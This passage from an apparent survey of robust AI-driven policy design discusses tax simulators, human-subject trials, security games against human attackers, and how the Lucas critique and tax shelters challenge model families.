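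Adaptive policies can lower the price of robustness more than either kind of limit can. In the earlier example, there are ten tax years and η is either 0.23, now the nominal value, or 0.30. A maxmin designer that must choose one rate for all ten years picks 15% and collects 15 coins in either case. If η is 0.23, the best rate for that value would collect 39 coins, so the price is 24 coins. The designer with memory, which cuts its rate only if the worker does not build, collects 39 coins if η is 0.23 and 13.5 if it is 0.30. Its guaranteed revenue is 1.5 coins lower, but it loses no revenue under the nominal model, provided that the first year's tax does no lasting damage and the worker does not mislead it.

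Xu and Mannor show that the best compromise can also require memory when the designer is unsure how its actions change the world, although finding it is then intractable in general.

Being able to change taxes does not by itself make a designer robust. The ordinary designer that Zhao and colleagues tested could revise its taxes during each episode, but it did worse than the fixed US federal rates on the more risk-averse workers. It had trained on only one population, so it had never needed to learn how to tell when people were more risk-averse than expected.

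## Tests on unseen agents and on people

A robust policy should work for people whose behaviour nobody simulated, so researchers need to test it on a population that played no part in training. There are five main ways to do this, listed here from the weakest test to the strongest:

1. Changing the parameters of the same simulator reveals whether a policy depends on exact values, such as η.
2. Replacing the agents with ones built differently, such as language models instead of reinforcement learners, reveals whether it depends on how simulated people make decisions.
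3. Moving the policy to another simulator also changes the markets and the list of possible actions.
4. Laboratory participants can do things that no programmer expected, but only within the rules of the experiment.
5. In field use, people can also hide income, move away or vote the government out. To learn much from this, researchers need similar places that kept the old policy.

Most tests of AI policy designers are of the weakest kind. For example, Zhao and colleagues used held-out taxpayers who differed from the training population only in η or in how noisily they chose.

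### Changed responses in a pandemic simulator

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the AI Economist's method to the COVID-19 pandemic. In its simulator, 51 learning agents represent the governments of the US states and Washington, D.C. Each sets the strictness of its restrictions on a ten-step scale and can change it at most once every 28 days. A federal designer sets direct payments of up to about $55 per person per day. Every government's objective is some mix of few deaths and high economic output.

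The simulator represents ordinary people only through two effects of stricter rules, which slow infection and raise unemployment. The researchers fitted both effects to data from 2020, then compared the simulator's predictions with outcomes in early 2021. The predictions explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% in deaths.

The learned policies were stricter than the real ones at first and relaxed sooner. Simulated federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments gained. The gains for states were smaller partly because the federal designer paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. This comparison replaces both levels of government with learning agents, so it doesn't show what the federal designer would achieve with real governors.

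Trott and colleagues then changed how strongly people respond to restrictions. They multiplied the unemployment response by values from 0.5 to 1.5 and the infection response by values from 0.85 to 1.15. The federal gain remained in most combinations and disappeared only when they distorted the responses strongly.

This was a check on a finished policy. Both multipliers stayed at 1 during training, so the designer earned no reward for doing well at other values. The researchers could have trained for robustness by randomizing the multipliers, and then tested the policy on values outside the training range.

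The check also favours the learned policies, which use data on unemployment and deaths to adjust to each combination, while the real policies stay as history recorded them. If restrictions had caused 50% more job losses, real governors would probably have eased them sooner. The multipliers change only how strongly people respond. Trott and colleagues note that people may tire of restrictions, making a second lockdown less effective than the first, but their simulator does not model this.

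A harder test would be to train a tax on reinforcement-learning workers and then impose it, unchanged, on language-model workers or on simulated households fitted to survey data. Levin and Williams did something similar when they tested their compromise interest-rate rule in five unfamiliar models.

### A tax trial with human participants

Zheng and colleagues ran their 2020 trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Groups of four US participants gathered materials and built houses in a simplified version of the AI Economist's world. Each episode lasted five minutes and contained ten tax periods. Each group was meant to play four episodes in random order: one without taxes, one with US federal rates, one with Saez's formula and one with a tax schedule from the AI designer. Participants earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

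The game differed from the simulation in several ways. Participants could not trade, because the researchers found no easy-to-use trading interface. Only building counted as labour. People produced less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the income brackets by three. They also replaced the AI designer, which could revise its taxes every period, with one fixed schedule. In simulation, the full designer had beaten Saez's formula by 16%, while the fixed schedule only roughly matched it.

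The first batch had 58 participants and 57 episodes. The AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's formula and the federal rates on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. The second batch had 57 participants and 68 episodes. For this batch, the researchers reported a different measure, which gives more weight to the utility of people with fewer coins, and the AI's schedule significantly beat all three alternatives. So a schedule learned entirely from simulated workers still worked with people, even though some of them trapped one another in corners.

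The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. In the first batch, the researchers treated each participant as a separate observation, although everyone in an episode shares the same equality and productivity. They also dropped 14 episodes with total output below 1,000 coins, because some participants had lost their connection or never moved. But a tax that discourages work also lowers output, so this rule could hide the failure that is most important to detect.

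The trial also controlled much of what a behavioural model can get wrong. Participants' bonuses depended on a utility score that rose with coins and fell with labour, so the researchers largely chose the participants' preferences. The screen also showed how many more houses would be profitable in the current tax period. This made the participants more like the simulated workers, so the trial provides little evidence about how people would respond to the tax if they had their own preferences and no such advice.

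### Patrol plans and human attackers

Experiments on security games are a much better way to compare robustness with its alternatives. In these games, a defender has too few guards to protect every target, so it commits to a patrol plan that sets the probability of guarding each one. An attacker learns something about these probabilities and chooses a target. The defender moves first and the attacker responds, as with a government and its taxpayers. But researchers can compute a patrol plan directly instead of training it, so differences between plans come mostly from their assumptions about attackers.

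Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, had 218 participants play 2,960 games as thieves choosing among eight doors, three of which had guards. Participants started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The researchers compared three main kinds of plan:

- The first assumes that attackers are perfectly rational.
- The maxmin plan prepares for any choice at all.
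- The robust plan assumes that an attacker picks some door within 2.5 points of the best one, and prepares for the most damaging of these. Zhao and colleagues' ε works in a similar way. In its full version, the plan also assumes that people lean towards believing that the guards are spread evenly.

In one set of payoffs, the plan for perfectly rational attackers should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game. When participants knew the exact probabilities, only 12.5% chose a door that gave the defender that much, and the plan averaged −2.19. The maxmin plan guaranteed −1.63. A robust plan gave the defender −0.30 at five of the eight doors. Since 95% of participants chose one of those five, it averaged −0.33.

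The researchers designed three of their four sets of payoffs so that small mistakes by attackers would hurt the defender, which favours robust plans. In one of those three, the plan for perfectly rational attackers still beat the others when participants knew the probabilities. A robust plan with different settings scored −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the rational-attacker plan, but the researchers tried those settings only after seeing the first results.

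Perfect rationality is an easy assumption to beat. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared a robust plan with one fitted to human choices. Their new robust plan limits the damage from each mistake according to its size:

defender's loss ≤ β × attacker's loss

With β = 1, the robust plan ensures that if an attacker gives up one point by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most one point. The fitted plan used the quantal response formula, with the noise level estimated from earlier experiments. Across 363 participants and 8,823 games, the robust plan usually did as well as the fitted plan or better.

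The fitted plan failed because its predictions were poor. A statistical test rejected them in 83 of 100 sets of payoffs. The researchers then re-estimated the noise separately for 15 sets in which the robust plan had won, and recruited new participants. The robust plan still won in eight sets and tied in seven, and the test rejected all 15 new predictions. The best-fitting amount of noise varied greatly from one set of payoffs to another. Here, an estimate of noise did not carry over to a game with different incentives, a question Evans and Ganesh's experiments had left open.

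Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, found a better behavioural model. They replaced expected payoff in the quantal response formula with a weighted sum:

appeal = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number. The weighted sum adds the reward and the chance of getting it, whereas a rational attacker would multiply them. But people may use rough shortcuts, and the weighted sum's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for the ordinary formula. The weights came from only 33 people playing ten games.

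The table combines the results of the two studies and shows the number of payoff sets in which one plan was significantly better for the defender. The first row covers 100 sets, and each of the other rows covers 22.

| Fitted plan and test | Fitted plan better | No clear difference | Robust plan better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Weighted sum, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
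| Weighted sum, against an improved robust plan | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The robust plan did better than a plan based on a poor behavioural model but worse than one based on a better model. The better model's advantage shrank when the attackers were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, or when the game grew from 8 targets to 24. The advantage recovered in the larger game after Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the model's weights from 388 choices. A robust plan is therefore most useful when researchers have no data on the people or the situation they face.

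Researchers can also combine the two approaches. The improved robust plan in the third row does this by using the weighted sum both to measure the attacker's losses and to choose β. It performed nearly as well as the fitted plan, with no clear difference between them in 14 of the 22 sets.

### A family of models tested on people

In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues tested plans built on a family of behavioural models. Participants played poachers choosing where to set a snare in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had rangers. The researchers estimated a separate set of weights, like those in the formula above, from each attack they had observed. They made one plan by averaging over all these models (Bayesian averaging) and another by preparing for the worst of them (maxmin).

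Each plan was tested on its own group of about 40 people, who were asked to play five rounds over several weeks. In the first round, every group faced a plain maxmin plan because there were no data yet. In the second, both family-based plans did significantly worse than plain maxmin would have. On one of the two maps, the worst-case plan beat plain maxmin in rounds four and five, but not by enough to make up for its early losses. The averaging plan did worst overall.

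The family contained many models, but they were too similar. At first, all of them were based on data from a round in which participants had seen only one patrol plan, so there was little information about how people would respond to very different levels of protection. None of the models allowed for attackers who learn from experience, though about 75% of successful poachers chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed.

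Kar and colleagues then built a single model that included learning and relied less on early data. The plan based on it beat all the others in every round. In the second round on one map, it scored −0.10, compared with −0.18 for plain maxmin and −5.26 for a plan based on a single model without learning.

Researchers have used human participants to test policies built on a family of behavioural models in security games, but not in taxation. Zhao and colleagues' robust tax and Agrawal and colleagues' policies have been tested only on simulated taxpayers. The security results may not apply to taxation, because each attacker acts alone, whereas taxpayers trade with one another.

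A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take an ordinary tax schedule and a robust one from the same simulator, randomly assign groups of participants to them, and decide in advance which episodes to exclude. They should also leave out the advice about which houses are profitable.

### Field use

Los Angeles International Airport has used a game-theoretic system to schedule its security staff since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used one since October 2009. The airport's system assumed perfectly rational attackers, and Pita and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a robust plan could improve it. The anti-poaching system PAWS originally used the averaging approach that later did worst in the poaching experiment.

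These deployments show that agencies are willing to use such plans, but not which plan works best. Attacks on airports are too rare to compare plans by counting them, and there is no identical airport following a different plan to serve as a comparison. Tax offices can learn more because they observe millions of responses every year. A government could introduce a new tax schedule in some regions first and compare them with the rest, although people might move or shift income between regions.

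## Whether a family of models answers the Lucas critique

Almost every method described so far trains the designer on simulated people whose basic characteristics stay the same under any policy. A worker may have an η of 0.23 or 0.30, but keeps that value when the tax changes. The Lucas critique is an objection to assumptions of this kind.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), aimed it at the statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. These models had the form

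y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy and e is a random shock. Here θ stands for the numbers that describe people's behaviour, such as the share of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated the economy under a new policy with the same θ. Lucas's argument against this needs three premises:

1. The equations summarize people's decision rules, and those rules are the best ones available given what people expect.
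2. The best rule depends on how prices, incomes and taxes tend to move, so people adopt a different rule when that pattern changes.
3. Government policy affects the pattern.

So θ depends on the policy π and should be written θ(π). An estimate made under the old policy may not describe behaviour under the new one.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well from one quarter to the next. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which works while policy stays roughly the same. A good forecasting record is therefore no evidence that a model can predict the effects of an untried policy.

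### Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and capital costs the firm 14% a year. Using the machine for a year costs $114 minus the $85 it is worth at the end, or $29. The table shows how a 10% credit changes this cost. The occasional credit lasts one year at a time. In a year without it, there is a one-in-five chance that it will return the next year.

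| Credit | Price now | Expected value in a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none expected | 100 | 85 | 29.0 |
| Permanent | 90 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Occasional, now off | 100 | 83.3 | 30.7 |
| Occasional, now on | 90 | 85 | 17.6 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by only $2.90, because it also lowers the price of used machines. Switching on the occasional credit lowers the cost by $13.10, 4.5 times as much, so firms have a much stronger reason to buy at once. The standard forecasts assumed that firms believed every credit was permanent. Lucas concluded that the actual effect of a temporary credit could be several times what these forecasts predicted, although the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust.

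The firm's costs and technology are the same in every row, and only the policy differs. Yet an economist who had measured the response to a permanent credit would badly mispredict the response to an occasional one. Lucas made a similar argument about inflation and unemployment, and one of the three models that Cogley and Sargent's simulated central bank used is based on it.

### A wrong parameter and a changing response

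A wrong η is a simpler problem than the one Lucas described. If real people have an η of 0.30 under every tax, the error is the same before and after a reform, so data from old taxes or a wider training range can help. In Lucas's case, the correct value changes with the policy, so an estimate that was right under the old policy is wrong under the new one, however much old data the researchers have.

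Domain randomization draws a behavioural model m independently of the policy π and rewards the designer with W(π, m). Lucas's argument implies that the reward should be W(π, m(π)), where the model depends on the policy.

A family of models gives some protection even then. If m(π) is in the family for every policy π, W(π, m(π)) is at least min_m W(π, m), so a maxmin designer's guarantee still holds. Bayesian averaging has no such guarantee, because a policy may make people behave like the models under which that policy does worst.

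### The case that simulation escapes the critique

Lucas's remedy was to model how decision rules change with the policy. Economists need to find the features of people and technology that are policy-invariant, meaning they stay the same under any policy, and then work out the best decision rule under each policy. In the tax credit example, these features are the cost of capital and the rate at which machines lose value.

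Researchers specify the simulated workers' aims and options, and the workers learn by trial and error how to behave under each tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". Their strongest evidence is that the workers learned on their own to bunch income into alternate years. A response rule fitted to data from an untaxed economy would have missed this behavior.

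*ADAGE* turns the same idea into a general framework for simulations of many interacting agents. In most earlier simulations, agents either followed fixed rules or learned rules that suited one environment. When housing regulations changed, for example, researchers had to redefine how agents behaved in one well-known model of the housing market. In *ADAGE*, each agent's behaviour is a function π_i(a | o_i, θ̂_i), where a is an action, o_i is what the agent observes about its own situation and θ̂_i is what it observes about the policy. The designer and the agents learn together until, ideally, none of them can do better by changing its own behaviour slightly.

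In the framework's tax experiment, a government sets the level and progressivity of taxes on income and on assets, and households choose how much to work and save in response. Under the learned taxes, they worked less, saved less and consumed more, and wages rose. A simulation with a fixed savings rate would have missed part of this response. The paper claims that conditioning behaviour on the policy "helps mitigate" the critique, a more cautious claim than Zheng and colleagues make.

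Karten and colleagues argue instead that voting mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy. In one version of their economy of language models, workers vote each year on whether to keep the current tax planner or replace it with a challenger.

Voting can remove a tax that has worked badly, but it does not help predict how people will respond to the next one. It may even make prediction harder, because Lucas thought that people's responses were predictable only when they understood the rule behind the policy. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year and each new planner reset the taxes, so social welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner.

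In all three systems, agents re-optimize within limits the researchers chose. *ADAGE*'s households have the same utility function under every tax, and Karten and colleagues' workers can change only their hours. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated economy does not contain "the full range of economic opportunities, costs, and decisions" that real people face. Re-optimization answers the Lucas critique only if real people's options, preferences and ways of learning also stay the same when policy changes.

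### Options that depend on the law

Tax law itself determines many of the ways in which people can avoid tax. Kopczuk (2004), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, tested whether this affects how strongly people respond to tax rates. He used a panel of US tax returns covering the two big reforms of the 1980s, and estimated an equation in which

elasticity of reported income = ε + βγ

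Here γ is the share of income that a taxpayer can deduct, ε is the elasticity of someone with no deductions, and β measures how much deductions add to it. For married taxpayers, β was 0.942 and ε was 0.086, not significantly different from zero, so those with nothing to deduct barely responded to tax rates.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many deductions, and the average γ fell from 0.120 to 0.073. By this formula, the elasticity fell from 0.199 to 0.155. Kopczuk concludes that tax elasticities are "fundamentally non-structural parameters", meaning that they depend on more than people's preferences and technology. The exact figures are less certain, because the estimates for single taxpayers were erratic and no single reform provided enough variation to measure the effect.

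The same formula gives an elasticity of 0.157 for people with incomes below $30,000 and 0.285 for those above $100,000, because the richer group has more to deduct. A researcher might reproduce this difference in a simulator by giving rich workers different preferences. The simulator would fit the data, but it would still predict a strong response from the rich if the government abolished deductions. Kopczuk's equation predicts that the elasticity would then be 0.086 for everyone.

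Slemrod and Kopczuk (2000) point out in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* that a government can also choose deductions and enforcement partly for their effect on the elasticity, so the best tax rate depends on what else the government changes. Kopczuk (2025) explains in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* that lower taxes on the rich might be best if deductions stay as they are, while higher taxes might be best if the government also removes deductions.

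This evidence counts against designers that treat the elasticity as fixed, and partly supports simulation. If simulated workers can claim deductions, the elasticity will change when the law changes. But the researchers have to include every important deduction and loophole, even those that people will invent only after the tax takes effect.

The 1986 change in the elasticity was also small enough for a family of models to cover. A designer trained on elasticities from 0.1 to 0.3 would have been prepared for both 0.199 and 0.155. But a slightly different tax rate can lead a business to move all its profits at once, which an elasticity estimated from small responses would not predict. The 1986 reform made the top tax rate on individuals lower than the rate on corporations, and Kopczuk describes a massive shift by businesses into a legal form whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income.

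### Incentives that change motives

Preferences may depend on policy as well. Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this a "preference-based Lucas Critique". Economists usually assume that a fine or subsidy changes what an action costs and leaves people's values alone. Bowles and Polanía Reyes relax this assumption in a model of how much someone contributes to a public project:

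a = b + v, without a subsidy

a = b + s + v(1 + c + ds), with a subsidy of s

Here b reflects the person's own benefit from the project, and v is the strength of their values. The effect on those values of having any subsidy at all is c, and the effect of making it larger is d. Suppose b is 2, v is 10, c is −0.2 and d is −0.03. The person contributes 12 without a subsidy, 10.7 with a subsidy of 1 and 13.5 with a subsidy of 5. If the subsidy did not affect the person's values, they would contribute 13 with a subsidy of 1 and 17 with a subsidy of 5.

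Bowles and Polanía Reyes estimated both effects from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, in which 192 German students could contribute to a shared fund. Without a bonus, students contributed 37 on average, while purely selfish players would have contributed 25. A bonus for the largest contributor raised contributions by about a quarter less than it would have if the students' values had stayed the same. Having any bonus at all also eliminated about a fifth of what students gave beyond the selfish amount.

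Policy can also strengthen values. Juan Camilo Cardenas ran an experiment with Colombian villagers who depend on shared natural resources. A small fine for overuse made them take less than self-interest or their earlier restraint could explain, and raising the fine had almost no further effect. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) cover 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a later version of the survey. They find that incentives weaken values more often than they strengthen them, but that many incentives work almost exactly as standard theory predicts. A designer therefore cannot assume that every tax or fine damages goodwill.

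Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, provide the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for being at least ten minutes late, and they removed it at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

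| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Without the fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A simulated parent with a fixed dislike of paying fines would have come late less often. But the result does not prove that the parents' values changed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest, as one explanation, that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine convinced them that nothing worse would follow. Learning agents could reproduce this if the simulator included their uncertainty about punishment. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and expect a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

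Removing the fine did not restore the earlier behaviour, so behaviour depended on past policies as well as the current one, which makes a policy designer's task especially difficult. The AI Economist's simulated workers have no values that a tax could weaken and no memory of taxes from earlier episodes. Researchers could add a norm to the workers' utility function and randomize its strength, but if they draw that strength independently of the tax, they are again assuming that the tax does not affect it.

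### How people learn about a policy

The way people learn can also depend on the policy. Lucas illustrates this with households that base their spending on their lasting income, which they have to estimate from yearly incomes that include temporary ups and downs. The best estimate is a weighted average of past incomes, with most weight on recent years. The weight on the latest year is

1 − [ 1 + q/2 − √q · √(1 + q/4) ]

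where q is the variance of lasting changes in income divided by the variance of temporary ones. If q is 1, the weight is 62%. If a policy doubles the typical size of temporary swings, q falls to 0.25 and the weight to 39%. A designer that revises taxes every year could cause such swings in take-home pay, and people would then have good reason to respond less to each year's pay.

Simulated households with a fixed weight of 62% would overreact. Reinforcement learners could adjust, but they do so by training over thousands of simulated years with the same designer. Real taxpayers would face the designer's policy for the first time, and it might be hard to explain to them how a neural network sets taxes. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

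The amount of noise in people's choices may also change with policy, since it varied with the payoffs in Pita and colleagues' security games. Taxes change payoffs too, so a value of λ estimated under one tax may be wrong under another. Training on a range of λ helps if the new value falls within it.

### A tax shelter that no model contains

A simple example shows how a whole family of models can fail together. Suppose a government wants to raise as much revenue as possible with a flat tax t, and revenue is

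R(t) = t (1 − t)^k

where k is the elasticity of taxable income. Revenue is highest at t = 1/(1 + k). The designer trains on a family with k equal to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75, for which the best rates are about 87%, 69% and 57%.

Now suppose a tax shelter becomes worthwhile once the rate exceeds 50%, and that it removes 30% of the taxable income that would otherwise remain. The table shows what each decision rule would recommend, and the revenue if k is really 0.75.

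| Decision rule | Tax rate | Revenue expected | Revenue with the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 57% | 0.303 | 0.212 |
| Bayesian averaging, equal weights | 73% | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| Minimax regret | 74% | 0.268 | 0.188 |

A 50% tax would raise 0.297 and, with the shelter, would be the best rate for all three values of k. But every model in the family recommends a rate above 57%, so none of the rules leads the designer to consider 50%. Maxmin does best of the three rules, but its revenue is 30% below the minimum it appeared to guarantee.

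Another tax on the sheltered income would reduce the loss. If that tax were 20%, revenue at the 57% rate would be 0.244, still well below 0.297.

Researchers might try to solve this by widening the range of k, but they could not tell from the data on k how far to widen it. If the family included a k of 1, a maxmin designer would choose 50% and avoid the shelter, which opens above 50%. If the shelter opened above 40% instead, the family would need a k of 1.5.

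Including a k large enough to imitate the shelter does not work either, because the response to the shelter begins at a particular tax rate and no constant k describes that well. Between tax rates of 50% and 57%, taxable income falls as fast as it would if k were about 3.1. A maxmin designer that treated 3.1 as a possible value of k at every tax rate would set a tax of about 25%. If k is really 0.75, that tax raises only 0.199, less than the 57% tax raises with the shelter open.

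### Letting the possible responses depend on the policy

One improvement is to include the shelter and make its use depend on the tax. Kopczuk explains that people avoid tax until hiding one more dollar costs them as much as the tax it saves. If hiding a dollar costs c dollars in fees and effort, people use the shelter when t is above c. The researchers can then use a range of values for c instead of widening the range of k to account for the shelter.

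If c, the cost of hiding income, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, a maxmin designer sets a tax of 30%, which guarantees revenue of 0.230, compared with 0.212 at 57%. If c could be as low as 0.25, avoiding the shelter would require a tax of 25% and raise only 0.201, so the designer accepts the shelter and returns to 57%. A small change in the researchers' belief about c therefore nearly doubles the tax.

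Zhao and colleagues' adversary already chooses from a different set of responses under each tax, because it recalculates which responses would be roughly sensible for the workers. Researchers could extend the method by adding a tax shelter with an uncertain cost, or a norm that weakens by an uncertain amount as the tax rises. This would cover only the kinds of change they had thought of, and they would still need evidence about how each response depends on the tax.

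### Unknown actions

In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proposed a way to prepare for actions that nobody has listed. He studied an employer who knows some of the actions a worker can take but thinks there may be any number of others. The employer chooses the contract with the highest guaranteed profit, and Carroll proved that this contract pays the worker a fixed share of output.

The same reasoning lies behind the 50% tax in Vairo's example of a known job that pays 100 coins and takes effort worth 25. Suppose the tax lets the worker keep a share α of any income. The known job is worth 100α − 25 to the worker. If the worker prefers some unknown job with average income y and effort c, then

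αy − c ≥ 100α − 25

Since c cannot be negative, y is at least 100 − 25/α. The government collects a share 1 − α of this, so its revenue is at least

(1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

The guarantee is highest when α is 0.5. The job must then pay at least 50 on average, so the government gets at least 25 in revenue without needing to know what the job is.

The guarantee depends on the worker benefiting only from income the government can see, so it can fail when the worker hides income. If the worker takes the known job and reports only 40 of the 100 coins, revenue is 20, below the supposed minimum. The worker keeps 80 coins instead of 50, and so has a reason to hide income.

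The argument can allow for a limited private benefit. If an unknown action could bring the worker a private benefit of up to 11 coins, the 25 in the formula becomes 36. The best tax falls from 50% to 40%, and the guaranteed revenue falls from 25 to 16. Someone still has to choose the limit of 11, and the true limit could depend on the tax.

Carroll's worker also wants only to maximize average pay minus the cost of effort. The method therefore no longer assumes that options are known, but it still assumes that preferences don't change with policy. It would not cover someone who stops cooperating because a tax seems unfair, unless the researchers counted the satisfaction of refusing as a private benefit and put a limit on it.

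An AI designer could train in a similar way. Researchers could give simulated workers an action with no preset result and let an adversary choose the result, as long as workers take the action only when they do better with it than with their known options. The designer would then learn schedules that leave little to gain from unknown actions. Nobody has proved that a flat share is best when many workers trade with one another, so the designer would have to search for the best schedule.

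### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A bank that predicts who will default, for example, changes the default rate by charging risky borrowers more. If D(π) is the distribution of data that results from using policy π, and ℓ is the loss, the aim is

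min_π E_{z∼D(π)} [ ℓ(z; π) ]

The simplest method is to deploy a policy, collect new data, find the best policy for those data and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if small changes in the policy change the data only a little and the loss function is well behaved. But it converges to a stable policy, meaning one that is best for the data it produces, which can be far from the best policy overall. One example is the 100% tax set by a government that takes current behaviour as given. The tax collects nothing, but no other rate would look better in that year's data.

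A robust version estimates how people respond to each policy and allows the true response to differ from the estimate by a limited amount:

min_π max_{D ∈ B(π)} E_{z∼D} [ ℓ(z; π) ]

where B(π) is the set of distributions close to the predicted one. This allows for an error in the predicted response to every policy. However, using a set of the same size for every policy can be useless. Suppose the designer allows 30% of taxable income to disappear at any tax rate. This covers the shelter, but it lowers every rate's guaranteed revenue by the same 30%, so the designer still chooses 57%.

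The set of models should probably grow as a policy moves further from past experience. Suppose past taxes never exceeded 40%, and the designer allows for the loss of an extra 1% of taxable income for each percentage point above that. With k at 0.75, the designer sets a tax of about 43%, which is below the shelter's threshold. If it allows for only half a percent per point, it sets a tax just under 50%, and a slightly smaller allowance would push the tax over the threshold.

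This method is useful because researchers do not have to name the mechanism they are worried about. But they do have to assume a limit on how fast behaviour can change with policy. A tax shelter that removes 30% of taxable income as soon as the tax rate passes 50% violates any such limit that starts from zero. Researchers also cannot tell from data on tax rates of up to 40% how fast the set should grow.

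### Introducing a tax gradually

A government could also raise the tax in small steps and compare the results with the forecast. Suppose it starts at 40% and adds 2 percentage points a year, with k at 0.75. Revenue matches the forecast up to 50%. At 52%, the government expects revenue of 0.300 but collects 0.210. If revenue normally varies by about 5% from year to year, a 30% shortfall is easy to notice, and the government can return to 50% after one bad year.

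Monitoring works without a list of possible responses, but only if people respond quickly. If the shelter spread over five years, removing another 6% of taxable income each year, the first shortfall would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. By the time the full 30% was gone, the tax could have reached 60%.

The government must also be able to undo the damage. Accountants who have learned to set up a shelter may keep offering it at lower fees, and then a return to 50% would raise only 0.208. The day-care parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, and tax evasion in Britain fell only gradually after the poll tax ended.

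Lucas's tax credit also shows why a trial can mislead. Firms respond much more strongly to a credit they expect to end soon, and people can move income into a year when they know taxes will be low. Kopczuk lists such retiming among the main problems in measuring how people respond to tax reforms. A short trial of a tax cut could therefore make the response look much larger than it would be under a permanent cut. It could also miss slower responses, such as training for a different job.

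Announcing the whole plan in advance would give people a stable rule to respond to, as Lucas recommended. The government could promise, for example, to raise the tax by 2 points a year and stop if revenue fell 10% short of the forecast. But this would invite the ratchet effect, because large taxpayers might accept a temporary loss of income to stop the increases. Even if the government relied on data from many small taxpayers, it would learn only about the tax rates it had tried.
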